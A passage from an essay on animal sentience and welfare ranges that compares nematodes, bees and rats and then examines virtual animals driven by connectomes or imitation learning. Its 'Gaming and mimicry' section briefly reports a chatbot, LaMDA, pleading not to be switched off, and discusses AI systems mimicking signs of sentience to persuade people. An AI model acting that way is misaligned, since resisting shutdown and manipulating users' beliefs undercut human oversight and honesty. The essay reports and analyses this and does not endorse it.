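The 0.005 is an assumed 0.5% chance that nematodes are sentient. The 5/80 comes from assuming that nematodes have five of 80 traits, all as simple as avoiding something harmful, and the 0.875 is the average value of a "likely yes". Multiplying the last two factors gives 0.055, so a worm's range would be about an eighteenth of a human's if it is sentient. Multiplying by the chance of sentience makes this 200 times smaller.

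By this result, it takes about 3,700 worms to match one person's range, but with 120 billion worms per person, the worms' combined range would still be 33 million times humanity's. The total would fall below humanity's only if each worm counted for less than about eight trillionths of a person. Fischer offered the result only to show how the formula behaves, not as an estimate for nematodes.

Laing asked why Fischer had used 0.5% when the team's own figure was 6.8%. With 6.8%, the product is 0.0037, nearly 14 times as large. But the 6.8% had a weak basis, because it began as an average of three researchers' views. Two of them gave nematodes a less than 1% and a less than 2% chance of being sentient. The third, Daniela Waldhorn, had said only that they were probably not sentient, which Duffy took to mean 10% to 35%. The midpoint of that range, 22.5%, accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the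 starting average of 7.8%. Evidence about the worms' traits then lowered the average to 6.8%.

Duffy calls her reading of "probably not" an off-the-cuff judgment and now thinks a lower figure is more appropriate. The median of the same distribution was 0.4%, close to Fischer's 0.5%. Grilo thinks the probability may well be above 10%.

Grilo's strongest objection is that the team was inconsistent. It gave silkworms an 8.2% chance of sentience, barely more than nematodes, yet it published a score for silkworms and said that the method doesn't apply to nematodes. Fischer concedes that he has no precise cutoff. He says that people normally build a model for a purpose and are wary of using it elsewhere, and that his team wanted to help with questions like whether hens matter much more than carp. This is a reasonable defense of the model's use, and the book leaves out both silkworms and nematodes.

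Grilo points out that the pleasure-and-pain model weights its 37 traits equally and ignores how complex an organism is, so a single trait graded "likely no" gives any organism at least 0.125 ÷ 37, or 0.0034. A bacterium would get this much if we assume it is sentient. Duffy replies that such grades were rare and that the other models give lower results. But a method that gives a bacterium credit for probably lacking a trait may also be giving insects too much.

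The large number of small animals remains a problem even if worms are left out. When Grilo set the welfare of every animal with fewer neurons than those in the book to zero, he still calculated that cage-free campaigns for hens would reduce the welfare of soil ants and termites by about 20 times as much as they would increase the welfare of hens.

Duffy doesn't think we should always act on such calculations. She compares doing so to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of getting it seems to justify handing over your wallet. Grilo replies that a probability of 6.8%, or even somewhat less, is far from minuscule. They disagree partly about how likely worms are to feel and partly about how to act on small probabilities, and more research on worms' behavior could help only with the first question.

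### Eight criteria for pain

A nematode's score depends heavily on how likely it is to be sentient. The most widely used way to organize the evidence for sentience is the set of eight criteria that Birch and colleagues proposed in 2021. The table shows which criteria bees meet and which ones the philosopher Kristin Andrews thinks nematodes meet.

| Criterion | Bees | Nematodes, according to Andrews |
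|---|---|---|
| Nerve cells that detect harm | Met | Met |
| Brain regions that combine information from several senses | Met | Met |
| Pathways from those nerve cells to those regions | Not shown | Not claimed |
| Painkillers or the animal's own chemistry change its response to harm | Not shown | Met |
| Motivational trade-offs | Met | Disputed |
| Tending the injured part of the body | Met | Not claimed |
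| Learning about harm that goes beyond simple association | Met | Met |
| Seeking painkillers when injured | Not shown | Not claimed |

Bees met only four criteria until Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, tested whether bees tend an injury. Scientists who doubted insect pain had often claimed that insects ignore their wounds, but nobody had measured this. The researchers touched one antenna of each of 30 bumblebees with a soldering iron heated to 65 °C, touched 28 others with an unheated iron and left 24 untouched. They then filmed every bee for 25 minutes.

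In the first two minutes, the burned bees groomed the touched antenna for an average of 6.7 seconds and the other for 0.8 seconds. Bees touched with the cold iron groomed the touched antenna for 1.2 seconds and the other for 0.6 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. Over the full 25 minutes, however, bees groomed a touched antenna much more than an untouched one, and heat made no difference.

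The burn therefore had a real but brief effect. Gibbons and colleagues note that grooming in other invertebrates is concentrated in the first few minutes after an injury, and that handling may have suppressed the bees' normal response. They also argue that the behavior needs the brain, because signals from the antenna go straight to it. But a behavior can depend on the brain without involving feeling. Stimulating certain neurons in fruit flies makes them groom their antennae, and a hot iron might simply activate a similar circuit more strongly than a cold one.

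With the fifth criterion, the evidence for bees moves from "substantial" to "strong" on the 2021 scale. The count combines bees, wasps and ants, so a single species might not have met all five. Adult flies and cockroaches already met six, which ranks flies above bees, whereas Rethink Priorities' scores rank bees above flies. Flies may have met more criteria mainly because they have been studied more, since fruit flies are a standard laboratory animal. Crump and colleagues found no adult insect that had convincingly failed a criterion when tested. Injured honey bees did not drink more morphine than uninjured ones, but honey bees lack the receptors for it.

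### Whether nematodes meet the criteria

Andrews argued in 2024 that nematodes clearly meet four of the criteria. They have nerve cells that detect harm, and regions of their nerve ring, the worm's equivalent of a brain, pass sensory information to a place that combines it. Morphine changes how quickly they respond to heat, and larger doses have larger effects. They also learn from taste, smell, temperature and oxygen levels. Meeting even three criteria would count as "substantial" evidence of sentience, the grade that bees had before the grooming experiment.

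Worms meet some of the markers used to identify conscious animals, but Andrews doesn't conclude from this that they are sentient. In *New paper in Mind & Language*, she says we must either accept that worms are conscious, reject particular markers, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine had taken the second option. She assumed that worms are not conscious and concluded that the markers they meet must be unreliable. Andrews takes the third because she thinks we need a secure theory of consciousness before we can sort animals into conscious and unconscious ones. Until then, she would have scientists work on the assumption that all animals are conscious and study how their experiences differ.

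Birch rejects all three options. He would accept nematodes as candidates for sentience if they met many of the criteria, and he doesn't think it would be absurd to regard any animal as sentient. But he doubts nematodes meet any criterion beyond the first. He counts a trade-off only if the animal represents a risk or an opportunity and weighs it, as hermit crabs and bees seem to do. A single inhibitory connection probably explains a worm's choice between hunger and drying out, and he thinks this is no more evidence of feeling than our own unconscious reflexes are.

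The 2021 wording of the criterion already required enough flexibility to show that the animal weighs its options centrally in a common currency, so Birch did not add this requirement later to keep worms out. The 2021 learning criterion also required more than a response to a single cue that overlaps with the harm, whereas much of the evidence that Andrews cites is habituation and simple association.

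Birch's case is weaker on the other criteria. He accepts that the worm's nerve ring, with about 185 neurons, combines information from several senses, which seems to meet the second criterion. Worms are also capable of second-order conditioning, which is now some evidence of learning beyond simple association. With those two and the nerve cells that detect harm, worms would reach "substantial" even without trade-offs or morphine. I think worms meet two or three criteria, more than Birch allows and fewer than Andrews claims.

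Birch treats all adult insects as "sentience candidates", animals with a realistic enough chance of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore it when making policy. He does this partly for consistency. He accepts all fish as candidates because they share midbrain structures that may be enough for feeling, and all insects share a central complex that seems to do a similar job. He classes nematodes and insect larvae as "investigation priorities", for which there isn't yet enough evidence to work out sensible protections. Silkworms are larvae, so Birch puts them in the same category as nematodes, which supports Grilo's complaint that Rethink Priorities treated the two differently.

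### Dropping one indicator

Worms stay last whichever of the four indicators in the first table we drop, because at least two of the remaining three rank them last. Their ranking on play is weak evidence, though, because nobody has looked for play in worms. Rodents' lead over insects is less secure. If we drop trade-offs, play favors rodents, repertoires favor insects, and learning doesn't separate them. Dropping play also leaves one indicator favoring each group. Rodents come out clearly ahead only if we drop repertoires, which there are good reasons to do anyway.

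Regrading a few traits could change the order of animals whose published scores are close. One trait graded "likely yes" adds about 0.011 to the simple sum, or 0.005 after we multiply by a roughly 45% chance of sentience. The gap between bees and salmon is 0.015, so three such traits could close it. No plausible change to a few traits would bring a bee's score level with a pig's.

Bees meet five of the eight criteria, and nematodes meet four on Andrews's count. If we drop either trade-offs or the tending of injuries, they tie at four. On Birch's count, nematodes meet only one, so bees stay ahead whichever criterion we drop.

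## How virtual worms, flies and rats are made to behave

The animals ranked so far are alive, but researchers have also built simulated worms, flies and rats that crawl, walk, groom themselves and find food. We could look for the four indicators in them too, but we would first need to know what produces their behavior. A virtual fly may walk because its program learned to copy real flies, because its simulated neurons are connected like a real fly's, or because someone wrote a walking routine by hand.

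### The parts of a virtual animal

A virtual animal has a body model, simulated senses and a controller, which is the program that turns sensory input into movement. A physics simulator calculates what happens to the body.

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, made one of the most detailed virtual bodies so far. They took a female fruit fly apart, imaged the pieces under a microscope and modelled them as 67 rigid parts, whose joints can move in 102 ways. To set the weight of each part, they weighed 52 flies, then removed the wings, legs, heads and thoraxes in turn and weighed what was left. They put the body into MuJoCo, a simulator that calculates how connected parts move under gravity, contact and the forces at their joints. They also added sticky feet and a simplified model of how air pushes on the wings.

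The simulation then runs in a loop. The simulator calculates what the animal's senses would register, such as the angle of each joint, the direction of gravity and the image at each eye. The controller turns this information into commands for the joints. The simulator then calculates the resulting forces and moves the body forward by a tiny step of time, which changes what the senses register next. For the fly, each step has to be about a tenth of a millisecond, because its wings beat around 200 times a second.

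*The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) describes two feedback loops, one between the nervous system and the body and one between the body and its surroundings. Most virtual bodies simplify the first loop by putting motors at the joints instead of muscles, because muscle properties are hard to measure. Vaxenburg and colleagues warn against treating the commands to these motors as nerve signals.

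### Copying recorded movement

Imitation learning trains a controller to reproduce recorded movements of a real animal. The controller learns which commands work through trial and reward, because many combinations of muscle forces produce the same movement and researchers can't tell from a video which one the animal used.

*MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make a virtual animal imitate a real one. Researchers film an animal, track points on its body and calculate the joint angles that best fit those points. An artificial neural network is then trained to move the virtual body through the same poses. The reward is higher the closer the body comes to those poses, and lower when it wastes energy. After each batch of attempts, the training program adjusts the network to make actions that earned more reward more likely.

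Vaxenburg and colleagues trained their walking controller on about 13,000 clips, totaling 64 minutes of walking, over roughly a billion simulated steps. On new clips, the virtual fly's heading was typically within 4° of the real fly's. Like a real fly, it kept at least three feet on the ground, and more when it walked slowly. It also learned to switch on its sticky feet when they touched the ground, although it wasn't rewarded for this. For flight, they had only 43 seconds of training recordings, from a larger species of fruit fly. They gave the controller a standard wingbeat and trained it to make small changes to that wingbeat.

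At every step, both controllers receive a command that specifies how the body's position and orientation should change. During imitation, this command comes from the real fly's path. To make the virtual fly steer by sight, Vaxenburg and colleagues froze the flight controller and trained a second network to turn camera images into commands. They chose the fly's goals by rewarding this network for holding a set height and speed over bumpy ground or through a winding trench.

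Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, recorded neurons in freely moving rats and used imitation learning to train a virtual rat to copy the rats' movements. In the motor cortex and part of the striatum, two brain regions involved in movement, the activity of the virtual rat's network predicted the firing of the real neurons better than any feature of the real rats' movements did. Aldarondo and colleagues took this as a sign that both regions work out the commands needed to produce a desired movement, which is the problem the network had learned to solve.

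Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Author Correction* that a bug had led them to exclude many good neurons. Fixing it increased the number of neurons from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex, and their conclusions were the same. These findings are good evidence that the network resembles a rat's brain in how it produces movement, but they don't show whether it resembles the parts of the brain that make a rat want to move.

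MIMIC-MJX, the successor to the virtual rodent's training method, runs on a single graphics processor. The original needed large computing clusters, and its makers never fully released it. Zhang and colleagues have used MIMIC-MJX on a virtual rat, fruit fly, worm, stick insect and mouse arm. They trained the rat on five-second clips and then tested it on three-hour recordings. In about 83% of attempts, it was still following the recorded movements after two minutes.

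Zhang and colleagues' network has two halves. The first compresses the next few target poses into a short code, called a "motor intention", and the second turns that code and the current sensations into joint commands. Researchers can freeze the second half and train a new first half on a different task, such as climbing out of a bowl. The virtual rat then uses ratlike movements to do something that no rat in the recordings did.

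### Running an animal's wiring

Researchers can also build the controller from a connectome, a map of an animal's neurons and their connections. The best-known example for worms is BAAIWorm, published in 2024. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes it. The model simulates all 302 neurons of the nematode, dividing each into several segments. The neurons drive 96 muscles in a soft body that swims through a three-dimensional fluid. As the worm moves through a food gradient, the concentration it senses changes, which affects its neurons and therefore its next movement.

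A connectome shows which neurons connect but not how strongly one affects another. Ma's team therefore adjusted the strengths and delays of the connections until the simulated neurons' electrical activity resembled that of real ones. When they altered the connections, the simulated worm moved differently, so its movement depended on the wiring. Its senses are much simpler than a real worm's.

Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, tested how much a fly's wiring can do with almost no fitting. The study simulated two connectomes of the brain and nerve cord, one from a female fly and one from a male, with about 160,000 neurons each. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses between the two neurons multiplied by a constant.

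This was enough to produce several reflexes. When the simulated mouthparts touched sugar, the fly extended its proboscis in all five runs with each connectome. When something pushed a leg joint, the leg resisted. With the male connectome, a dark disc expanding on one side set off a take-off signal on that side. But the legs never held the body up, and the fly tipped over instead of walking. To get it to walk, Muñoz Arias had to add an engineered controller driven by three types of descending neurons, the cells that carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord.

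One reason for the failures is that connectomes are incomplete. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) found in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* that the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump failed to activate the jump muscle's neuron in their model. In a real fly, the two neurons are also joined by an electrical connection that the connectome doesn't record. When the researchers added one by hand, the pathway worked.

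### Training a network with a fly's wiring

The third approach keeps the wiring fixed and trains the parts around it. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) connected a map of the fly's brain to the virtual body that Vaxenburg and colleagues had built. They kept the connections and their strengths fixed, and trained one small network to feed sensory input into the brain and another to turn the brain's output into joint commands. They also trained a set of numbers describing how each neuron responds.

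The wired network first learned to imitate the controllers that came with the body, which had learned from recordings of real flies. It then improved by trial and reward. Jin and colleagues trained three other networks the same way. The table shows by how many degrees each fly's orientation differed from its target.

| Network | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Turning sharply at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
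| Fly connectome | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Connectome with its connections shuffled | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random network | 12.1 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8 | 13.9 |

The real wiring did best in both conditions, so it carries some useful information about how to control a fly's body. The shuffled and layered networks also learned to walk, but less accurately. Training can also make up for errors in the wiring. Jin and colleagues' network walked even though they treated glutamate as a signal that excites other neurons. Muñoz Arias treated it as inhibitory, and at least some of the fly's glutamate neurons do inhibit other neurons.

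### The fly that Eon Systems showed

In March 2026 a San Francisco company released a video of a virtual fly that follows taste cues toward banana slices, stops to groom when virtual dust builds up, then walks on and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse's brain within two years. The video drew millions of views, and many people took it to show that someone had uploaded a fly.

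Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The brain is an existing model with about 140,000 simple neurons and 50 million connections, similar in kind to the one Muñoz Arias used. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing model with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the body senses into activity in particular sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads the activity of a few output neurons, and moves the body accordingly.

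Dust, for example, activates touch neurons in the antennae, which activate descending neurons that switch on a grooming controller. Two other descending neurons steer, and a third sets the forward speed. A motor neuron called MN9 triggers feeding. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. But a real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon accepts that its few controls cover only a small part of what those neurons do.

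Eon lists other limits. The simulation largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, whereas a real fly's response to sugar depends on whether it has just eaten. The visual system runs, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. Simulated threats activate escape neurons in the brain model, but Eon had not yet connected those neurons to the body. Eon also says that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviors, and that the virtual fly doesn't prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behavior.

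Accounts differ on what was trained. Eon says imitation learning produced the movement controllers, and that its team chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects them. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method, to join the pieces together. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls the walking and grooming hard-coded routines. Eon says it used NeuroMechFly's walking controller with slight changes, and Vaxenburg and colleagues describe that controller as "heuristically designed", meaning that people worked it out using rules of thumb. When the video came out, Eon had not released the code that connects the brain to the body, so outsiders couldn't check which account was right. In all of these accounts, the pattern of steps came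 from something other than the connectome.

This was the critics' main complaint. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, argues that a body that can already walk can turn almost any signal into a convincing step. It adds that the scene may have been so simple that only one action made sense at each moment. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist who helped make the Vaxenburg fly, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Another group had just used a worm's connectome to drive a fly's body.

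Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, largely conceded the point, saying that the fly was not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He had also helped write the stricter definition in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), under which an emulation has to produce a system's outputs through the same internal causes, while a simulation only has to match them. By this standard, the Eon fly doesn't emulate walking. Its feeding and grooming signals come closer, because experiments on real flies have confirmed most of the brain model's predictions about which neurons drive those behaviors.

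### Adding learning and needs

Eon's fly lacks two things that are especially relevant to the indicators. One is learning, and Minnick and colleagues added a form of it in October 2026. They ran the female connectome in NeuroMechFly without training any part of it, and let the fly search for 32 odor sources in nine walled arenas. It reached 95% of them, compared with 18% when they shuffled the network's connections.

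The researchers then tried to teach the simulated fly to avoid an odor. In the mushroom body, the insect learning center, some output neurons drive approach and others drive avoidance. While the fly walked in the odor, a reinforcement signal weakened the connections that let the odor activate many of the approach neurons. All 20 simulated flies reached the odor's source before training, and none did afterwards.

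A control showed that the flies weren't yet learning about the odor. Flies that received the reinforcement signal without the odor avoided the source just as much, because about two-thirds of the mushroom body's odor-coding cells fired even when there was no odor. In a real fly, only 5–10% respond to any given odor. Minnick and colleagues reduced the strength of one class of connections in the olfactory system to 15% of its original value, which made the cells' firing depend on the odor. After that, all 20 flies that received only the signal reached the source, and none of the 20 that received the signal with the odor did.

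The modified fly had therefore learned an association, but the researchers supplied much of the machinery. They imposed the reinforcement signal themselves instead of having the fly's own dopamine neurons produce it, and they wrote the rule that turns the fly. In simplified form, the rule is:

turn toward the left = approach score × (odor on the left − odor on the right)

The approach score is the balance between the two kinds of output neuron. Before training, it was 1.41, so the fly turned toward the stronger smell. After training in the modified network, it was −0.53, so the same rule turned the fly away.

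Muñoz Arias rebuilt the navigation experiment and found that the rule accounted for most of the fly's success. The copy wasn't exact, as the rebuilt fly reached 22.8 of the 32 sources on average, compared with 30.25 in the original. Without the rule, the fly found 1.9 sources, no more than a random walk. When the approach score, the only number the network contributes, was fixed at 1, the fly found 23.5 sources with its real wiring, 22.9 with shuffled wiring and 24.8 with its mushroom body disabled. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show that the connectome computes the turn. The learned avoidance depends on the same rule.

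*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) reports that odor learning in a simulated fly brain can be undone. A model would need this kind of reversible learning to pass a reversal test.

The virtual worms, flies and rats also seem to lack needs, such as a hunger that grows over time and changes what they choose. The closest thing to such a hunger is in the simulated foragers of *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System* (2025), which each have a store of energy. When researchers held that store at different levels, parts of the forager's network settled into different states. Foragers with more energy also kept farther apart. However, these foragers are much more abstract than the virtual animals.

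### Which indicators virtual animals have shown

No virtual animal has clearly made a motivational trade-off. Minnick and colleagues came closest when they ran their fly's network without the body. Sugar made MN9 fire 1.9 times a second, and increasing amounts of bitter taste reduced this to 0.76 and then 0.02. The response depended on both good and bad tastes, much as the response of the worm's circuit depends on both food odor and fructose, but the network had no hunger that could change how much each taste counted. In Muñoz Arias's male fly, a touch on the antenna made the fly back away if it had no command to walk, stop if the command was moderate, and only slow down if the command was strong. This looks like a balance between two motives, but the experimenter set the strength of the command.

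Virtual animals have small behavioral repertoires. Eon's fly walks, turns, grooms and feeds. Muñoz Arias's fly has a wider set of reflexes but can't walk without help. An imitation-trained animal gets its repertoire from recordings of real animals, so behavior-sorting software would count as many behaviors in a perfect copy of a mouse as in the mouse itself.

The modified fly has shown simple association, and a virtual rat has shown more flexible learning. In *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, a simulated rat with 67 bones, based on measurements of seven real rats, learned to find its way through mazes when the goal moved, a detour became necessary or a shortcut opened. Learning that the goal has moved resembles reversal learning, since the rat must give up a route that used to work. No virtual animal seems to have passed a series of reversals or shown all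 the abilities that make up unlimited associative learning.

Nobody seems to have reported play in a virtual animal. A controller could presumably learn to reproduce play-fighting from recordings of young rats, but Zhang and colleagues trained their virtual rat only on clips of walking, rearing and grooming.

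## Why behavior is weaker evidence in a virtual animal

A virtual animal can behave like a real one even if its controller works nothing like the real animal's nervous system. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting the wiring of a nematode worm to the body of a virtual fly.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Brunton and colleagues used the virtual fly that Vaxenburg's team built. Its six legs have 42 motors, and 148 sensors report the angles of the legs and body and how fast these angles change. The worm's connectome has 302 neurons, 82 of them sensory. The researchers connected the fly's sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random, so a neuron that detects a chemical in a real worm might receive the angle of a fly's leg joint. They based the strength of each connection between the worm's neurons on its number of synapses and did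 not train these strengths.

The only trained part was a decoder, an artificial network that turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. It learned by imitating recordings of walking flies.

The virtual fly walked realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has in its whole body. Brunton and colleagues call the model meaningless because its walking is not evidence of how either animal moves. All the learning happened in the decoder, so they think a randomly connected network would have worked equally well. Such a network turns its input into many different signals, and training only has to find a combination of them that moves the legs correctly. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons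 give deep learning enough to work with.

The three reviewers of *The digital sphinx* accepted its warning but found gaps in the experiment. One objected that Brunton and colleagues never tried replacing the worm's network with a random or shuffled one. Jin and colleagues' random network walked straight but went badly wrong on sharp turns, so a random network could probably replace the worm's for simple walking, though perhaps not for everything.

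Two reviewers pointed out that walking is rhythmic. Worms crawl in regular waves, so the decoder may have used a rhythm that the worm's wiring produces naturally. Or the rhythm may have come from the fly, whose sensors sent the worm's neurons a signal that repeated with every step. Either way, the same method might fail on behaviors without a rhythm, such as navigating by sight.

The third reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known it from the start. Someone who put a fly's connectome in the same body, with sensible connections to its sensors, might get equally good walking and conclude that the model worked like a fly. Anyone who judges a virtual animal only by watching it has the same problem. Another reviewer suggested that a meaningful model might use only a few of its neurons, but nobody has tested this.

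### Two explanations for the same behavior

We treat an animal's behavior as evidence of feeling for three reasons. In people, feelings seem to help produce certain behaviors, such as protecting an injured arm. Other animals are related to us, and their nervous systems evolved to solve similar problems, so similar behavior in them probably has a similar cause. And in most cases, nothing has shaped the animals to look as though they feel.

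The third reason has exceptions, and we treat them differently. A plover with a nest on the ground may drag one wing as if it were broken, which lures predators away from her chicks. We don't take this as evidence that her wing hurts, because we know the display works by looking like an injury.

An imitation-trained controller is a more extreme exception. Training makes its movements match the recordings whether or not the controller contains anything like the mechanism, meaning the process that produces the behavior in a real animal. That mechanism might be a feeling, or whatever brain activity a feeling consists of.

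Suppose we start out 20% confident that an animal has the mechanism. We think it has a 90% chance of showing some behavior if it does and a 30% chance if it doesn't, so the behavior is three times as likely with the mechanism. When we see the behavior, our confidence should rise to

0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

Now suppose we train a controller to copy the behavior, and training succeeds 95% of the time with or without the mechanism. The calculation becomes 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.76) = 0.2, so seeing the behavior doesn't change the probability that the mechanism is present. The table adds two intermediate cases, and every case starts from 20%.

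| Case | Chance of the behavior with the mechanism | Chance without it | Confidence after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real animal | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Controller trained to copy the behavior | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| Controller trained to copy a behavior that is hard to fake | 95% | 50% | 32% |
| Controller that shows the behavior without training on it | 30% | 10% | 43% |

The third row shows the weakest point in the argument. If a behavior is so complicated that a network can hardly produce it without developing the mechanism, successful copying is evidence after all. Walking is clearly not that complicated, since a worm's wiring and a trained decoder are enough to produce it. Nobody knows whether trading off pain against food is that complicated, or whether the full set of abilities in unlimited associative learning is.

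Imitation also makes it harder to combine several indicators. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), which proposes a framework for protecting AI systems that might be conscious, accepts that nobody has solved the problem of mimicry. But it argues that a system that mimics one kind of evidence won't automatically produce consistent evidence of every other kind. This helps if the kinds of evidence are independent. Four independent indicators, each three times as likely to appear with the mechanism as without it, would raise our confidence that the mechanism is present from 20% to 95%.

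However, a controller that learns from recordings of whole animals can acquire all four indicators from those recordings. A real rat's trade-offs, learning and play are already consistent with one another, so a good copy of the rat will be consistent too. If copying explains all four indicators, we should still be only 20% confident.

### How a copy could match each indicator

Motivational trade-offs would be among the easier indicators to copy. The amount that Balasko and Cabanac's thirsty rats drank varied smoothly with temperature and sweetness. A controller could learn this relationship from recordings of the rats. It would also choose sensibly at new combinations, because networks are good at filling in between learned examples. But it would receive temperature only as a number, and it would not need to be cold or thirsty.

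Researchers could change the size of a virtual animal's repertoire by changing its training clips. If they trained a virtual rat on recordings of rats and squirrels, it might show more behaviors than either animal does. If they left out the grooming clips, it might never groom. The network could have the same number of artificial neurons in both cases, and we would have no reason to think the extra clips had widened its welfare range.

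A very short program can do well at reversal learning by repeating its last choice if that choice brought a reward and switching if it didn't. After each swap, it makes one error and then chooses correctly until the next swap. It would get the best possible graded score, 1, though it remembers only one choice and one outcome.

A copied rat could even pass the test without using the reward. If experimenters always swapped the rewards after 30 trials, a controller trained on recordings of complete sessions could learn to start changing its choices at about trial 31, with a realistic number of errors. We would discover this only by running a session in which the rewards stayed the same, because the copy might still switch when a real rat would have no reason to.

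A controller could learn to imitate play from recordings of young rats wrestling. The virtual rats' behavior would meet several of Burghardt's criteria for play, since they would repeat an incomplete version of fighting that did nothing for them at the time. His criterion that play be voluntary or rewarding would be harder to apply. The training program does give the controller a "reward" for matching each pose, but this is a number that the program uses to adjust the network, and only during training.

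A copy could reproduce the subtler evidence too. A network trained on recordings of all 16 rats that Hinchcliffe and colleagues tickled, with each rat labeled, could reproduce each rat's calls and preferences, and therefore the correlation between them.

In each of these cases, the score depends on the animals in the recordings or on a rule that someone wrote. The score might summarize a real rat's behavior well, but it would be little evidence of the welfare range of the program that copied the rat.

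### Gaming and mimicry

Andrews and Birch describe a similar problem in AI systems that learn from human writing. In an essay that YFile (2023) excerpts, they define "gaming" as a non-sentient system using human-generated training data to mimic behavior that is likely to persuade people that it is sentient. Their example is LaMDA, a Google chatbot that pleaded not to be switched off. When a person talks about their hopes and fears, that is evidence of sentience. But LaMDA's training data already contained discussions of what an AI would have to say to convince someone that it was sentient, so its plea was not the same kind of evidence.

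Gaming does not require an intention to deceive. According to a quotation from the essay published by LSE (2023), persuading users could serve many of an AI system's objectives even if the system had no feelings. A virtual fly has no users to persuade, but like a chatbot, it was trained on data that included the behavior we would take as evidence.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that a language model's behavior is weaker evidence than an animal's because the model's training objective could also explain it. Imitation learning raises the same problem for a virtual rat, except that the virtual rat copies a real rat.

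One proposed solution is to test only systems that have never been exposed to the relevant material. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) explains why this is difficult with language models. A model would presumably need to have read about feelings to understand the test questions, but then its answers might repeat what it read.

Virtual animals largely avoid this dilemma because a trade-off test doesn't need words. Researchers could train a virtual rat only on recordings of walking, then put food on the far side of a hot floor. The rat would need some way of sensing heat and getting hungry, but it could face the choice without having seen another rat make it.

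The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober reach a similar conclusion by comparing robots with aliens in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2026). They imagine aliens that build spacecraft, communicate and cooperate, and argue that we should assume by default that such aliens are conscious. If intelligent-seeming species have evolved many times and only ours were conscious, we would be inexplicably lucky, much as if we lived at the exact center of the universe.

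They don't extend this assumption to a robot designed to mimic conscious beings. If an alien steps out of a spaceship and greets us, the best explanation may be that it is conscious. If a social robot greets us, we already have another explanation, that engineers wanted it to look friendly. Two beings could therefore behave the same way and still deserve different initial judgments because of how they came to exist.

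Schwitzgebel and Pober's mimics are systems that people design to get a reaction from an audience. Aldarondo and colleagues built their virtual rat to study movement, so it isn't a mimic in the full sense. But the same reason for caution applies, since the virtual rat moves like a rat because it was trained to imitate recordings of real rats.

The way a virtual animal was built can also strengthen the evidence from its behavior. In workshop slides, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) say that their argument against mimics doesn't apply to AI built on other principles. Minnick and colleagues didn't train their virtual fly to copy anything, so imitation can't explain how it reaches odors. But Muñoz Arias found that a rule Minnick's team wrote themselves can explain it, so ruling out imitation doesn't rule out every competing explanation.

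### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a thought experiment about behavior that looks intelligent but isn't. Programmers write down every conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps basing those replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores all the conversations. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each new sentence, it does the same with the whole exchange so far.

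Block's machine could hold a sensible conversation about anything, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

He then extends the example to a robot with a body. An animal's senses can distinguish only a finite number of states in a finite time, so programmers could in principle list every sequence of sensations and choose a response to each. The robot would behave like a person in every situation without thinking. A virtual fly's behavior could in principle come from such a list too, including its behavior on every test of trade-offs, learning and play.

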